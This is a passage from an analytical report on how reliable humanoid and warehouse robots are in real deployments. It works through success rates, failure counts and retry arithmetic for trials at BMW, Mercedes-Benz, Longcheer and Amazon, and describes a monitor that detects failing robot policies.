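DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. According to 凤凰网科技, success rates rose 30 to 100 percent over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. These look like relative gains, in which case a 100 percent rise could mean going from 45 to 90 percent or from 10 to 20 percent.

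Absolute figures are available for the previous model. Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on Apollo 2 and other robots, in July. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the results. Apollo used the same make of five-fingered hand as in the Mercedes-Benz trial. The Franka Duo is a pair of arms with simple two-finger grippers.

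| Robot and model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Gemini Robotics 2 | Sweeping with a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo, Gemini Robotics 2 | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, Gemini Robotics 2 | Handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo, Gemini Robotics 2 | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo, Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Franka Duo, Gemini Robotics 2 | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
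| Franka Duo, Gemini Robotics 2 | Kitting varied tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, Gemini Robotics 2 | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Apollo 2, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Kitting brackets at Mercedes-Benz | 96% |

The factory figure is higher than any of the laboratory ones, although distribution shift would be expected to lower it. This is weak evidence about the effect of factory conditions, because the newer model explains part of the difference and the choice of task probably explains more. The laboratory tests spread one model over many kinds of manipulation, some of them chosen because they are hard for fingers. At Mercedes-Benz the robot had weeks of training on one job with rigid parts. A better comparison would use the same policy on the same bracket task in a mock-up and on the line, with a few hundred attempts in each. Cardenas's remark implies that Apptronik has such numbers.

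Xiaomi provides even less data for comparison. 量子位 reports that Xiaomi's general-purpose VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, ranks first on two benchmarks, but a rank does not show how often a robot succeeds, and neither benchmark involves loading nuts.

### BMW: many hours and no success rate

The longest of the three trials was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with robots from the American company Figure. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers 11 months of work by its second-generation humanoid, Figure 02. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. They lifted three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a welding fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. The whole cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, with 37 seconds for loading once the fixture's door opened. The robots had to place each part within 5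 millimetres of its target position in about two seconds.

Figure reports that the trial ran in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, totalled more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts, and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars. BMW gives the same number of cars over ten months and says the trial demonstrated safe, precise and repeatable work under production conditions (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*).

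Figure set two reliability targets for each shift. All three parts should be in place on more than 99 percent of cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset the robot. The company does not say how often the robots met either target.

Completing a shift without an intervention is a much stricter target than 99 percent accuracy. A ten-hour shift has about 429 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that succeeds on 99 percent of cycles fails about four times per shift. If each of those failures needed a person, only one shift in 75 would pass without an intervention. For nine shifts in ten to pass without one, failures that need help could occur in only about 250 cycles per million, one-fortieth of the failure rate the accuracy target allows. Figure 02 could have met both targets only by recovering from nearly all its failures without help or by far exceeding 99 percent accuracy.

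The published totals also leave some time unexplained. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at the required pace, but Figure reports more than 1,250 hours. The robots may have worked more slowly than planned, waited for the line, stopped for faults or spent some of those hours on testing. The cause matters to a plant manager, because a robot that waits for the line is doing its job, while one that takes 150 seconds per cycle is too slow.

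Even so, BMW's trial, unlike the others, lasted through six months of daily work. That exposed the robot to many batches of sheet metal, several seasons and considerable wear, none of which occur in a three-hour trial. The number of failed loads over those 30,000 cycles would be among the most useful figures in the field. If exactly 300 loads had failed, the failure rate would be 1 percent, with an uncertainty of only about 0.1 percentage points either way.

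### When the robot itself breaks

Figure says the forearm was the hardware part that failed most often on its Figure 02 robot. The forearm has to fit three directions of movement into a tight space, where its motors heat up. heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* attributes the weakness to thermal stress. A small circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the robot's main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the cables that flexed with every movement, and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the main computer.

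Figure calls the number of hardware failures minimal but doesn't give it. One breakdown in 30,000 cycles is 33 ppm, and ten would be 333 ppm, however good the policy was. For breakdowns alone to stay below 10 ppm at this pace, a robot would have to run for about 2,300 hours between them, nearly a year of ten-hour weekday shifts. Makers of conventional arms claim 40,000 hours or more between breakdowns. Those arms are bolted to the floor, run on mains power and have about six large joints, while a humanoid has dozens of smaller joints, many of them in its hands. Apollo 2's hands have 22 degrees of freedom each.

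Breakdowns also last longer than the policy's mistakes. Suppose Figure 02 had ten breakdowns in its 1,250 hours and each took four hours to repair. Repairs would then take an average of 19 minutes per ten-hour shift. The four failed loads in a shift at 99 percent success would take about four minutes to clear, at one minute each. A laboratory that measures success per attempt would record only the failed loads, because researchers don't start a rollout with a broken robot.

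Spare robots can make up for much of this loss. Xiaomi's two robots already covered for each other during charging, and the same arrangement would keep a station running when one broke, though the factory would have to buy a second humanoid. Humanoids also need charging, which fixed arms don't. Monitor reports that Apollo 2's predecessor ran for four hours on a battery, and BMW lists wireless charging among the features meant to keep Figure 03 available for more of the day.

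Repairs can also affect how well the policy works. A new forearm will differ slightly from the old one in the joint angles its sensors measure and the play in its joints, and the policy was trained on data from other hardware. Figure built calibration tools for use in the plant so that its robots would perform consistently. A factory with 50 humanoids would have to recalibrate after every repair.

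### What a line changes

Production lines differ from laboratories partly because of the parts. Stamped sheet metal varies with the coil it came from and the wear of the press tool, and soft plastic varies with its temperature when it left the mould, so whole batches can differ. If one delivery of Xiaomi's panels were slightly thicker than the last, the panels would jam more often in every slot, and a trial of three or eight hours could easily miss that delivery.

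Bins get harder to pick from as they empty during a shift. In a full bin, the brackets on top are visible and easy to reach. The last few lie flat on the bottom or against a wall, where a hand has little room to get under them. If a tester refills the bin between attempts, as is convenient in a laboratory, the test leaves out the hardest picks. On a production line, the robot has to empty each bin before the next one arrives, or someone has to deal with the leftover brackets.

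Fixtures and racks wear, forklifts knock them, and the light changes during the day. In the LIBERO-Plus simulations, moving the camera was enough to make many policies fail. A humanoid's cameras move whenever it walks, so it has to stand in almost the same spot each time or tolerate a different view. Xiaomi's eight-hour run covered one shift, so it may have included a change in daylight but was too short to include a change of season.

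The line's pace affects the success rate because recovering from errors takes time. At BMW, 37 seconds for three parts leaves about 12 seconds for each. A robot that drops a part and needs 15 seconds to pick it up again would count as successful in a laboratory but would delay the line. Retries help most where the cycle has time to spare. Production engineers therefore need the share of cycles that the robot completed correctly within the takt, which can be well below its eventual success rate.

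Finally, nobody resets the scene on a production line. At Xiaomi, a dropped panel stayed on the floor until the wheeled robot fetched it, and anything left behind can make the next failure more likely.

Car makers have responded partly by choosing jobs where failures matter less. Figure 02 loaded a welding fixture, where a late part delays the cell within seconds. BMW is now starting Figure 03 on logistics work, taking unsorted parts from large containers and placing them in a trolley in assembly order. A driverless vehicle or tugger train carries the trolley to the line. Xiaomi's panel racks and Mercedes-Benz's brackets are the same kind of work. Sorting happens before assembly, so a full trolley gives the robot time to retry, charge or wait for a repair before anyone runs out of parts. The risk shifts from stopping the line to sending a wrongly sorted part on to the car.

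A station that builds the car directly has less of this slack. IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) reports a forecast that some car makers could automate all their assembly by 2030, but it lists wiring harnesses and cabin fitting as jobs that humanoids are unlikely to master soon.

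## AGIBOT's 64,828 tasks on a tablet line

Electronics factories have had humanoids move finished tablets in and out of test machines, an easier job than fitting wiring harnesses. AGIBOT, a Shanghai robot company founded in 2023, has been working on this since December 2025 at a Nanchang plant owned by Longcheer, which designs and builds devices for brands such as Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo. Unlike the companies in the car trials, AGIBOT has published both the number of attempts and a success rate.

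### What the robot does

AGIBOT's Genie G2 has a wheeled base, a waist that bends and twists, and two arms with seven joints each. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes its work at Longcheer's final inspection stations, where it picks a tablet off a conveyor, inserts it into a test machine, and then sorts it as good or defective based on the machine's result. The robot and the machine therefore have to exchange signals over a data link as well as fit together physically.

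The tablet line lacks most of what makes manipulation hard. Each tablet is rigid, flat and identical to the last until the line switches models. The fixture stays in a known place, and the order of steps hardly varies. The robot has to place the tablet to within about a millimetre, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That tolerance is ten times tighter than the one in LIBERO-Industry, but much looser than a circuit-board line requires.

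Factories have automated this kind of loading for years, but Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) explains that product models change so often that fixtures and programs have to change with them. AGIBOT argues that the G2 is flexible because it needs no custom tooling and takes at most four hours to retrain for a new model.

The same robot has done much worse on another job. At the end of 2025, a G2 system at a plant of the car-safety supplier Joyson had a success rate of about 99 percent, which means it failed roughly a hundred times as often as AGIBOT reported at Longcheer six months later. Some of the gap must come from those six months of development, but the difference between the jobs probably explains a good part of it.

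### Eight hours without an error

In April 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced that several G2 robots had joined Longcheer's production line. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours with no errors. By the zero-failure bound, this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1,300 ppm.

Completing 2,283 tasks in eight hours means one every 12.6 seconds, but AGIBOT says one operation takes 18 to 20 seconds, so a single robot could complete at most 1,600. Perhaps two robots shared the station, which would also explain AGIBOT's figure of up to 310 units an hour, since one robot could handle no more than 200. Or the company may have counted loading and unloading as separate tasks, in which case the run covered only about 1,140 tablets and the bound per tablet is about 2,600 ppm.

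Two versions of AGIBOT's announcement give different success rates for this period. The one on its website gives "over 99%" in continuous operation, while the newswire version, dated a day later and otherwise almost identical, gives "over 99.9%". Both mention about 3,000 units per shift, so the first rate would allow up to about 30 failures a shift and the second about three.

The eight-hour run of 2,283 tasks without a failure fits a success rate of 99.9 percent much better than one of 99 percent. A robot that succeeded exactly 99 percent of the time would complete such a run about once in nine billion tries, and a 99.9 percent robot would do so about once in ten. AGIBOT also reports more than 140 hours of cumulative operation, enough for 17 eight-hour runs. A 99.9 percent robot would have about a five in six chance of completing at least one of them without a failure. If AGIBOT picked its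 best eight hours, the lack of failures is little evidence that the success rate is above 99.9 percent.

It is also uncertain whose robot it was. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) credits a run of 2,283 tasks in eight hours to a G2 from PIABOT Robotics at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Gasgoo's *PIA Automation's G2 Robot rolls off mass production line* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of the machine builder PIA Automation also produces a G2, which uses AGIBOT's GO-1 model. Two companies may therefore be presenting the same design and result as their own.

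### Six days on camera

From June 23 to 28, eight G2 robots ran a whole section of tablet inspection while AGIBOT broadcast them live. AGIBOT (2026) reports more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, a task success rate of 99.99 percent and a line output of 17,625. The live broadcast is better evidence than a streak chosen afterwards, because AGIBOT could not leave out a bad day. However, AGIBOT chose when to hold the broadcast, and did so after six months of debugging.

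Accounts of the working hours conflict. The Shanghai government's article describes "continuous 24/7" operation, and the headline of Jin (2026), *Люди так не могут*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports almost three days of work without a break. Zhang gives a schedule of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., in line with the factory's own. Six 11-hour days make 66 hours, which fits AGIBOT's figure, whereas six days around the clock would make 144. The "almost three days" in the Russian headline appears to come from dividing 64 hours by 24.

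The daytime schedule is almost certainly the right one. It matters for reliability because the robots had 13 hours off every night, when staff could charge, clean and recalibrate them. The run also didn't show what happens when a robot stops overnight.

### From a percentage to a failure rate

AGIBOT did not publish the number of failures, but the percentage narrows it down. A rate that rounds to 99.99 percent lies between 99.985 and 99.995, which for 64,828 tasks means between four and nine failures. (If the company dropped the extra digits instead of rounding, there were six at most.)

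The rule of three covers only runs with no failures. For a run with a few, the usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when failures are rare and independent and their underlying rate is constant. If runs of this length produce λ failures on average, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

If there were six failures in the 64,828 tasks, the observed rate would be 93 ppm, with a 95 percent interval from 34 to 201 ppm. The limits are average failure counts per run divided by 64,828. The upper limit uses an average of 13.06, at which a run would have six or fewer failures only 2.5 percent of the time. The lower limit uses 2.20, at which a run would have six or more only 2.5 percent of the time.

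| Failures in 64,828 tasks | Observed rate per task | 95 percent interval per task | Rate per tablet, if each failure hit a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 ppm | 17 to 158 ppm | 227 ppm |
| 6 | 93 ppm | 34 to 201 ppm | 340 ppm |
| 9 | 139 ppm | 63 to 264 ppm | 511 ppm |

These failure rates are far below 1 percent, at which the robot would have failed about 650 times in six days, but well above 10 ppm. A robot with a 10 ppm failure rate would fail four or more times in only about one of every 230 runs of this length.

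The upper end of the interval for six failures is nearly six times the lower end. Estimating the rate to within about 20 percent would take roughly 100 failures. At 93 ppm, that means about a million tasks, or more than three months at June's daily pace. The six-failure interval may itself be too narrow, because one dropped data connection could spoil several tasks in a row.

The April result is consistent with the June rate, because a robot that failed at 93 ppm would complete 2,283 tasks without an error about four times in five.

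### Tasks and tablets

Each tablet took about 3.7 tasks on average (64,828 divided by 17,625). Gasgoo's November article names four kinds of test in the section: multimedia interface, audio, stray radio emissions and coupling. A task was therefore probably taking one tablet through one test, with people or other machines handling some of the tests. Longcheer's customers buy tablets, so the failure rate per tablet matters to them. If the six failures each hit a different tablet, that rate would be about 340 ppm.

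Some reports apply the 99.99 percent to tablets instead. For example, 紫牛新闻's *智元第15000台具身机器人下线，创下量产新纪录* (2026) gives it alongside an output of more than 17,500 units. If the percentage refers to tablets, it would mean one or two failures in six days, or 57 to 113 failures per million tablets.

Zhang's account of one failure suggests that AGIBOT counted tasks rather than tablets. Early in the broadcast, a robot lost communication with its test machine, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The success rate fell to about 99.96 percent, which corresponds to one failure in roughly 2,200 to 2,900 attempts. At their average pace over the six days, the robots would have completed that many tasks in about two and a half hours. That many tablets would have taken eight to ten hours, close to the end of the first day.

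If so, AGIBOT recorded the episode as one failure although it involved two tablets. If every failure involved two tablets, the rate per tablet would be closer to 680 ppm than 340.

### What the count leaves out

AGIBOT does not define a task, a failure or a retry. If a robot fumbled a tablet and picked it up again, the attempt probably counted as a success, since the tablet reached the tester. A factory would mostly count it as a success too, provided the tablet wasn't scratched. But this means the 99.99 percent isn't comparable with a first-attempt rate such as the 99.95 percent pick-up rate of a good placement machine, which may well be more reliable despite its lower figure.

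The robots had some time for retries. Two robots shared each of the four tests, so each robot handled a tablet about every 28 seconds, and AGIBOT says one operation takes 19 to 20 seconds. A faster line would remove that spare time. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that matching the pace of human workers at very high reliability is "the key problem we still need to solve".

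Putting a faulty tablet among the good ones might not count as a failure either, though these stations are the last check before shipment. The Shanghai government's article reports that the robots separated good tablets from bad with a 100 percent success rate, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many tablets were bad. If 2 percent failed a test, the robots sorted about 350 bad ones, and they could have done so perfectly even if they misplace almost one in a hundred bad tablets in the long run.

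The failure Zhang describes began with a data link, and the policy may have worked correctly. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Between December and June, engineers from the two companies fixed about 60 problems, including misread sensors that caused collisions and mismatched communication protocols that lost commands. Most researchers' evaluations would include neither kind of problem, because laboratory robots seldom have to communicate with test machines.

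The numbers are AGIBOT's own, and none of the accounts mentions an outside tally. Anyone could watch the broadcast, but checking the count would have meant following eight robots for 64 hours. Gasgoo notes that the public material also omits the recovery time after a fault and the number of engineers the robots need behind the scenes. If all six failures needed a person, the section needed help about once every 11 hours. That would be a good record for a line of eight robots, unless staff were also stepping in for things that AGIBOT didn't count as failures.

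### Plans for a hundred robots

In April, AGIBOT planned to expand the deployment to 100 robots by the third quarter of 2026. It delivered its 15,000th robot, a G2, to Longcheer on June 28. Gasgoo's November review of the company's factory projects still lists eight robots on the Longcheer line and does not mention the planned expansion.

The work has spread to other plants. Lens Technology, which makes glass and components for phones, plans to put dozens of G2s on smartphone test lines. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) reports that the first G2s are loading and unloading trays on the chip-testing floor of the packaging company JCET in Shanghai. These jobs closely resemble the one at Longcheer, so much of the engineering should carry over. AGIBOT says the first workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks.

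At June's pace and a failure rate of 93 ppm, a fleet of a hundred robots would have a failure about every 50 minutes. AGIBOT would have to reduce the failure rate per robot as the fleet grows, or employ people to attend to stopped robots.

### Worken

On October 29, 2026, AGIBOT (2026) proposed a measure of productive robot work called Worken, a blend of "work" and "token". The company had by then built 20,000 robots, as 温 (2026), in *机器人也有"考核标准"了 智元发布首个"工时KPI"Worken*, reports, and it wanted a figure for what they accomplish. The formula is:

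Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output efficiency ratio

胡 (2026), in *给机器人算"绩效"*, explains the three terms. Active robots are those at work rather than in a warehouse. Autonomous hours exclude work that depends on people. The efficiency ratio is how much human labour the robot's output is worth. Koetsier (2026), in *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker*, compares the result to a count of full-time-equivalent staff, which a finance department already knows how to use.

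In the June broadcast, eight robots working for 64 hours make 512 robot-hours. At 80 percent of a worker's output, that would be about 410 Worken. AGIBOT has calculated Worken for the Longcheer line, but the total 胡 reports comes from a theme park in Zhuhai, where 300 robot entertainers produced 33,480 Worken, or about 112 each. That could mean 112 hours at a human level of output or 224 hours at half that level, and it is hard to say what the human baseline for a robot dog would be.

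Worken would fall if a robot sat idle or worked slowly, which a success rate would not. But it barely changes with the differences in failure rate that matter at the ppm level. If the robots at Longcheer had failed 60 times in June instead of six, and each failure had stopped one robot for two minutes, as in Zhang's example, they would have lost less than two more hours out of 512. Their failure rate would have risen tenfold, but their Worken would have fallen by under half a percent. A faulty tablet among the good ones would not lower Worken unless the efficiency ratio deducted it.

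In *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, O'Shei (2026) welcomes the shift away from counting shipments but expects problems with two of the terms. Powered-on time can hide operator interventions, resets and pauses for overheated joints, and any ratio to human output depends on how narrowly the task is defined. Both objections concern who does the measuring, which for now is AGIBOT itself. The company uses Worken internally, has applied to trademark the name, and has only begun to consider charging customers by it.

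The formula does not count the people who look after the robots. AGIBOT told 胡 that its large deployments began with one attendant per robot and later reached one for every three, with a target of one for every ten by the end of 2026. Longcheer's eight robots would need nearly three attendants at one to three and less than one at one to ten, but their Worken could be the same in both cases.

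## Warehouse picking: errors caught and retried

AGIBOT's target of one attendant for every ten robots depends on how many failures the robots can correct without help. Warehouses already use picking robots, which move goods from bins into boxes or onto conveyors and correct many of their own failures. In a 2026 assessment of autonomous robots, the research group Epoch AI rated five industrial tasks and found only one in production use, picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility. It estimates that these deployments are more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent.

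Those figures come from interviews with roboticists. Amazon's engineers have published counts that show lower success rates per attempt. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) used data from a deployed Amazon system that had about 11 successes for every failure, or 92 percent. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (仲, 2026) reports 93.7 percent for Robin, an Amazon arm that picks up packages. Yet Amazon was using thousands of such arms by October 2026 and expected to more than double their number during the year.

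The people Epoch AI interviewed may have meant the share of items that end up in the right place after any retries, not the share of attempts that succeed. A robot that fails on one pick in 12 can still be worth buying if most failures delay it by only a few seconds.

### What Vulcan senses and what it declines

Amazon stores much of its stock in fabric shelving units called pods, which mobile robots carry to workstations. Each compartment holds up to about ten items behind elastic bands. A robot system called Vulcan Stow puts new stock into the compartments, and another, Vulcan Pick, takes out items customers have ordered. Amazon uses both systems mainly for the top rows, which employees need a step ladder to reach, and for the rows just above the floor.

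Park, Kulick and colleagues describe the picking system in *Vulcan Pick*. One arm hooks the bands aside, and the other uses a suction cup to pull the item onto a conveyor that rises to just below the compartment. Force sensors on both arms detect unexpected contact. A pressure sensor and a flow meter show whether the suction cup has a good seal, and a camera on the picking arm tracks every item in the compartment ten times a second.

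Amazon's software screens each request before sending a pod to the robot. It uses pictures taken elsewhere in the warehouse to check that it can identify the item, that nothing blocks the item, that there is room to lift the item over the lip of the compartment, and that the item has a surface the suction cup can hold. Requests that fail any of these checks go to a person at a manual station. When the pod arrives, the robot checks again with a better camera and may still reject the request.

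During a pick, the robot can correct itself in three ways. If the seal is poor, the robot finds the item's new position and grips it again, up to three times. If the item comes loose on the way out, the robot goes back for it. If a neighbouring item is about to slide out too, the arm stops and pushes both back.

When these corrections fail, the warehouse software reassigns the request to a manual station. A mobile robot then carries the pod to a person, so nobody has to come to the robot, but the extra trips can congest the floor. The table shows what happened to the requests from January to March 2025.

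| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct item delivered to the conveyor | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot declined because it found no safe plan | 1,270 | 19.4% |
| Robot tried to extract the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Elastic bands would not open | 93 | 1.4% |
| System fault | 41 | 0.6% |

Park and colleagues report a 90.9 percent success rate, which covers only the 5,157 requests on which the robot tried to extract an item. The robot declined another 1,270 requests, each of which used a pod trip but put no goods at risk. Before Amazon introduced the advance screening, the robot declined more than 60 percent of requests at the station.

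These are early figures. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* reported in May 2025 that Vulcan had finished its pilot and was ready for beta testing, and the robots have probably improved since.

### Failures that cost time and failures that cost more

In 308 of the failed extractions, Vulcan Pick simply didn't get the item out. The item stayed in its compartment, and a person could pick it later. The other failures were more serious. The robot pulled out more than one item 121 times, dropped items outside the conveyor 20 times, took the wrong item 16 times and damaged something seven times. (These add up to 472, so a few attempts probably had two failures.)

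Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, report on 100,000 attempts by Vulcan Stow, with human annotators checking every outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85,859 | – |
| Item did not go in, but the robot kept hold of it | 9,311 | Time |
| An item fell to the floor | 3,767 | Time, and a person to pick it up |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 819 | A person to put it right |
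| Item damaged | 244 | The item |

The 9,311 cases in which the robot kept the item are easy to recover from. The robot measures the space in a compartment by pushing the contents aside with a thin metal plank. If there isn't enough room, it returns the item to a rack that holds up to 32 items and can try it later in another compartment.

Hudson and colleagues write that many drops have the same causes as these harmless failures, except that the robot did not detect the lack of space or the bad insertion and carried on. For example, a soft toy in a plastic bag bent over the edge of the compartment without pushing back hard enough for the force sensors to register. If we count every defect as a failure that the robot did not catch in time, it caught 9,311 of 14,141 failures, or 66 percent.

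Detecting a problem also helps only if the robot acts on it. On 4.8 percent of stows, the bands did not open fully. The robot could detect this but continued, because finishing took only one to four more seconds and worked 60 percent of the time. These stows caused 19 percent of the drops. Amazon is developing a model for deciding when to abort.

### The arithmetic of checking and retrying

*OPA-Pack* (2025) reports that 2 percent of picks failed in a laboratory system for packing boxes. The system used the simplest kind of check and retry. It detected these failures from the pressure in the suction cup, scanned the scene again and repeated the pick.

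Suppose a robot fails on 1 percent of attempts, a check catches 99 percent of its failures, and the robot gets one retry. If the retry also fails and the check catches it, a person steps in. For every million items:

- The first attempt fails on 10,000. The check misses 100 of them, which escape, and catches 9,900.
- If the retry is independent of the first attempt, it fails on 1 percent of those 9,900, or 99 items.
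- The check misses about one of the 99 and catches 98, which go to a person.

About 101 items per million therefore escape, and 98 need a person. With f for the failure rate, d for the share of failures the check catches and g for the share of retries that fail, the general formulas are:

escapes = f × (1 − d) × (1 + d × g)

interventions = f × d² × g

The best case is a retry whose outcome is independent of the first attempt. Often the cause of the first failure is still present, so the outcomes are correlated. The table keeps the first-attempt failure rate at 1 percent and varies the check and the retry.

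| Failures the check catches | Retries that fail | Escapes (ppm) | Need a person (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% (independent) | 101 | 98 |
| 99% | 50% | 150 | 4,900 |
| 99% | 100% | 199 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 1% (independent) | 1,009 | 81 |
| 90% | 50% | 1,450 | 4,050 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 15 | 4,990 |

If failures are correlated, so that half the retries fail, attendants have to intervene fifty times as often, but undetected errors rise only by half. Even if every retry failed, undetected errors would at most double. A check that catches 90 percent of failures instead of 99 lets about ten times as many through. It also slightly reduces attendants' work, because they don't respond to failures the check misses.

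### How often Vulcan's retries work

Park and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how correlated real failures are. Without the corrections during the pick, 4,447 of the 5,157 attempts would have succeeded, or 86 percent. The corrections rescued 243 of the other 710, about a third. If retries had been independent, a single retry would have rescued 86 percent of those failures.

Some of the 710 could not be rescued, such as a wrong item already on the conveyor. Even if we count only the 243 rescues and the 308 missed picks that remained, the robot recovered at most 44 percent, although it could try up to three times. This is much closer to the 50 percent rows in the table than to the independent ones, because an item that shows the robot only its narrow edge, or is wedged behind the lip of the compartment, is just as hard to grip a few seconds later. Zhu and colleagues also saw the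 packing robot in Erlangen try to recover from mistakes and fail again.

A retry is more independent of the first attempt if the conditions change in between. Vulcan Stow changes them by putting the item back in the rack and later trying another compartment, and Vulcan Pick changes them by handing the request to a person.

In *The 99.9% Chasm*, Gonzalez, who writes for the picking-robot seller Nomagic, argues against relying on attendants. Gonzalez calculates that a robot making 600 picks an hour with a 5 percent failure rate has 30 incidents an hour, enough to keep a person following it around. That assumes the robot can't correct any of them. With a check that catches 99 percent of failures and one retry for each failure caught, about 15 incidents an hour would need a person if half the retries failed, and between one and two if the retries were independent of the first attempts.

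Gonzalez argues that a robot needs a 99.9 percent success rate, and describes success as a warehouse that runs for 16 hours without an intervention. At 600 picks an hour, that is 9,600 picks, and a 99.9 percent robot would fail on about ten of them. To have an even chance of getting through all 16 hours without an intervention, it could need help on only about 72 picks per million, so it would have to correct most of its own failures.

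### False alarms, lost time and damage

The table's figures are for a check that never flags a good pick. If the check wrongly flags 1 percent of good picks, about 9,900 successful first attempts per million trigger a retry, the same number as real failures do, so half of all alarms are false. With independent retries, interventions rise from 98 to about 390 ppm, because some good retries set off the alarm again. If the item itself causes the false alarm, for example because the camera misreads its shiny packaging, the retry will probably trigger it too, and most of those 9,900 items will go to a person.

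Retries also take time. Vulcan Stow needed 11 to 14 seconds on average for a successful stow, depending on the method, and 18 to 20 seconds when the item did not go in. These unproductive attempts were 9 percent of the total but took about 15 percent of the robot's working time. The robots still stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

Retrying a pick cannot repair a damaged item. In both Vulcan systems, between 1.5 and 1.7 percent of failures damaged an item. If a robot with a 1 percent failure rate damaged goods in the same proportion, it would spoil about 150 to 170 items per million, more than the 101 that escape in the example above. To reduce this damage, the robot would have to fail less often or damage fewer items when it fails.

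Force sensing helps a robot match its grip to the item. *Amazon's Vulcan robot uses force sensing to stow items* (Oitzman, 2025) quotes Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, as saying that a heavy physics textbook needs a firmer grip than a thin cardboard box of medicine. In the deployment Hudson and colleagues describe, the gripper squeezed everything with the same force, and crushed lightweight boxes accounted for 10 percent of the damage. They expect that adjusting the grip to the item's weight would prevent most of these cases.

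### A mispicked parcel and a badly seated connector

Retrying works well in warehouse picking because failures are usually easy to detect and reverse. A pressure sensor can detect an empty suction cup, a scale can detect an extra item, and a barcode scan at the packing station can identify a wrong one. The item is normally undamaged, so the robot or a person can try again without the error reaching the customer.

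A connector pushed only most of the way into its socket is harder to find. It may look right and carry current during the final test, then work loose from vibration weeks later. Retrying is also riskier, because a second push on a misaligned connector can bend a pin, and the next station may already have covered the connector with another part. For this kind of job, d in the formula is lower, and a failed attempt is more likely to do damage.

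Epoch AI reports that the battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. This is impressive because the attached cables twist and sag. But if the other 1 percent of connectors were badly seated and the final test found 90 percent of those, about 1,000 bad connections per million would still reach customers. Checking each insertion, such as by measuring the force as the connector goes in or tugging it lightly afterwards, would probably catch more of them.

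### Detecting when a learned policy is failing

A pressure reading is enough to detect most failed picks with a suction cup, but no single sensor shows when a learned policy is failing to fold a carton or push a chair. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), presents a monitor called Sentinel that checks for two kinds of failure. Sentinel needs only successful runs and a description of the task, not examples of failure.

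The first kind is erratic movement. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the beginning and then plan again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. When a policy is working well, the overlapping parts agree. A policy in unfamiliar conditions may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later on the right. But a single plan can also change by chance, because these policies draw each plan at random from many reasonable ones. Sentinel therefore draws a whole batch of plans each time, measures how far the new batch differs from the old one over the period both cover, and keeps a running total:

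score = distance(batch 1, batch 2) + distance(batch 2, batch 3) + ...

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Agia sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final scores from successful runs, so about one successful run in 20 should trigger a false alarm.

The second kind of failure is a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. Its plans agree with one another, so the consistency score stays low. For these cases, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, a general AI model that can interpret images, to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model receives video of the robot, a description of the task and the time limit. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to knock something over.

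The table gives results for a simulated task in which two robots close a box and for a real robot that pushes a chair. The real-robot test had ten failed and ten successful runs.

| Monitor | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

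Each monitor catches failures the other misses. In a separate simulated test of confident mistakes, plan consistency alone caught 44 percent of failures, and the two together caught 93 percent. The vision-language model needs video, because when Agia gave it a single image, it raised a false alarm on every successful run.

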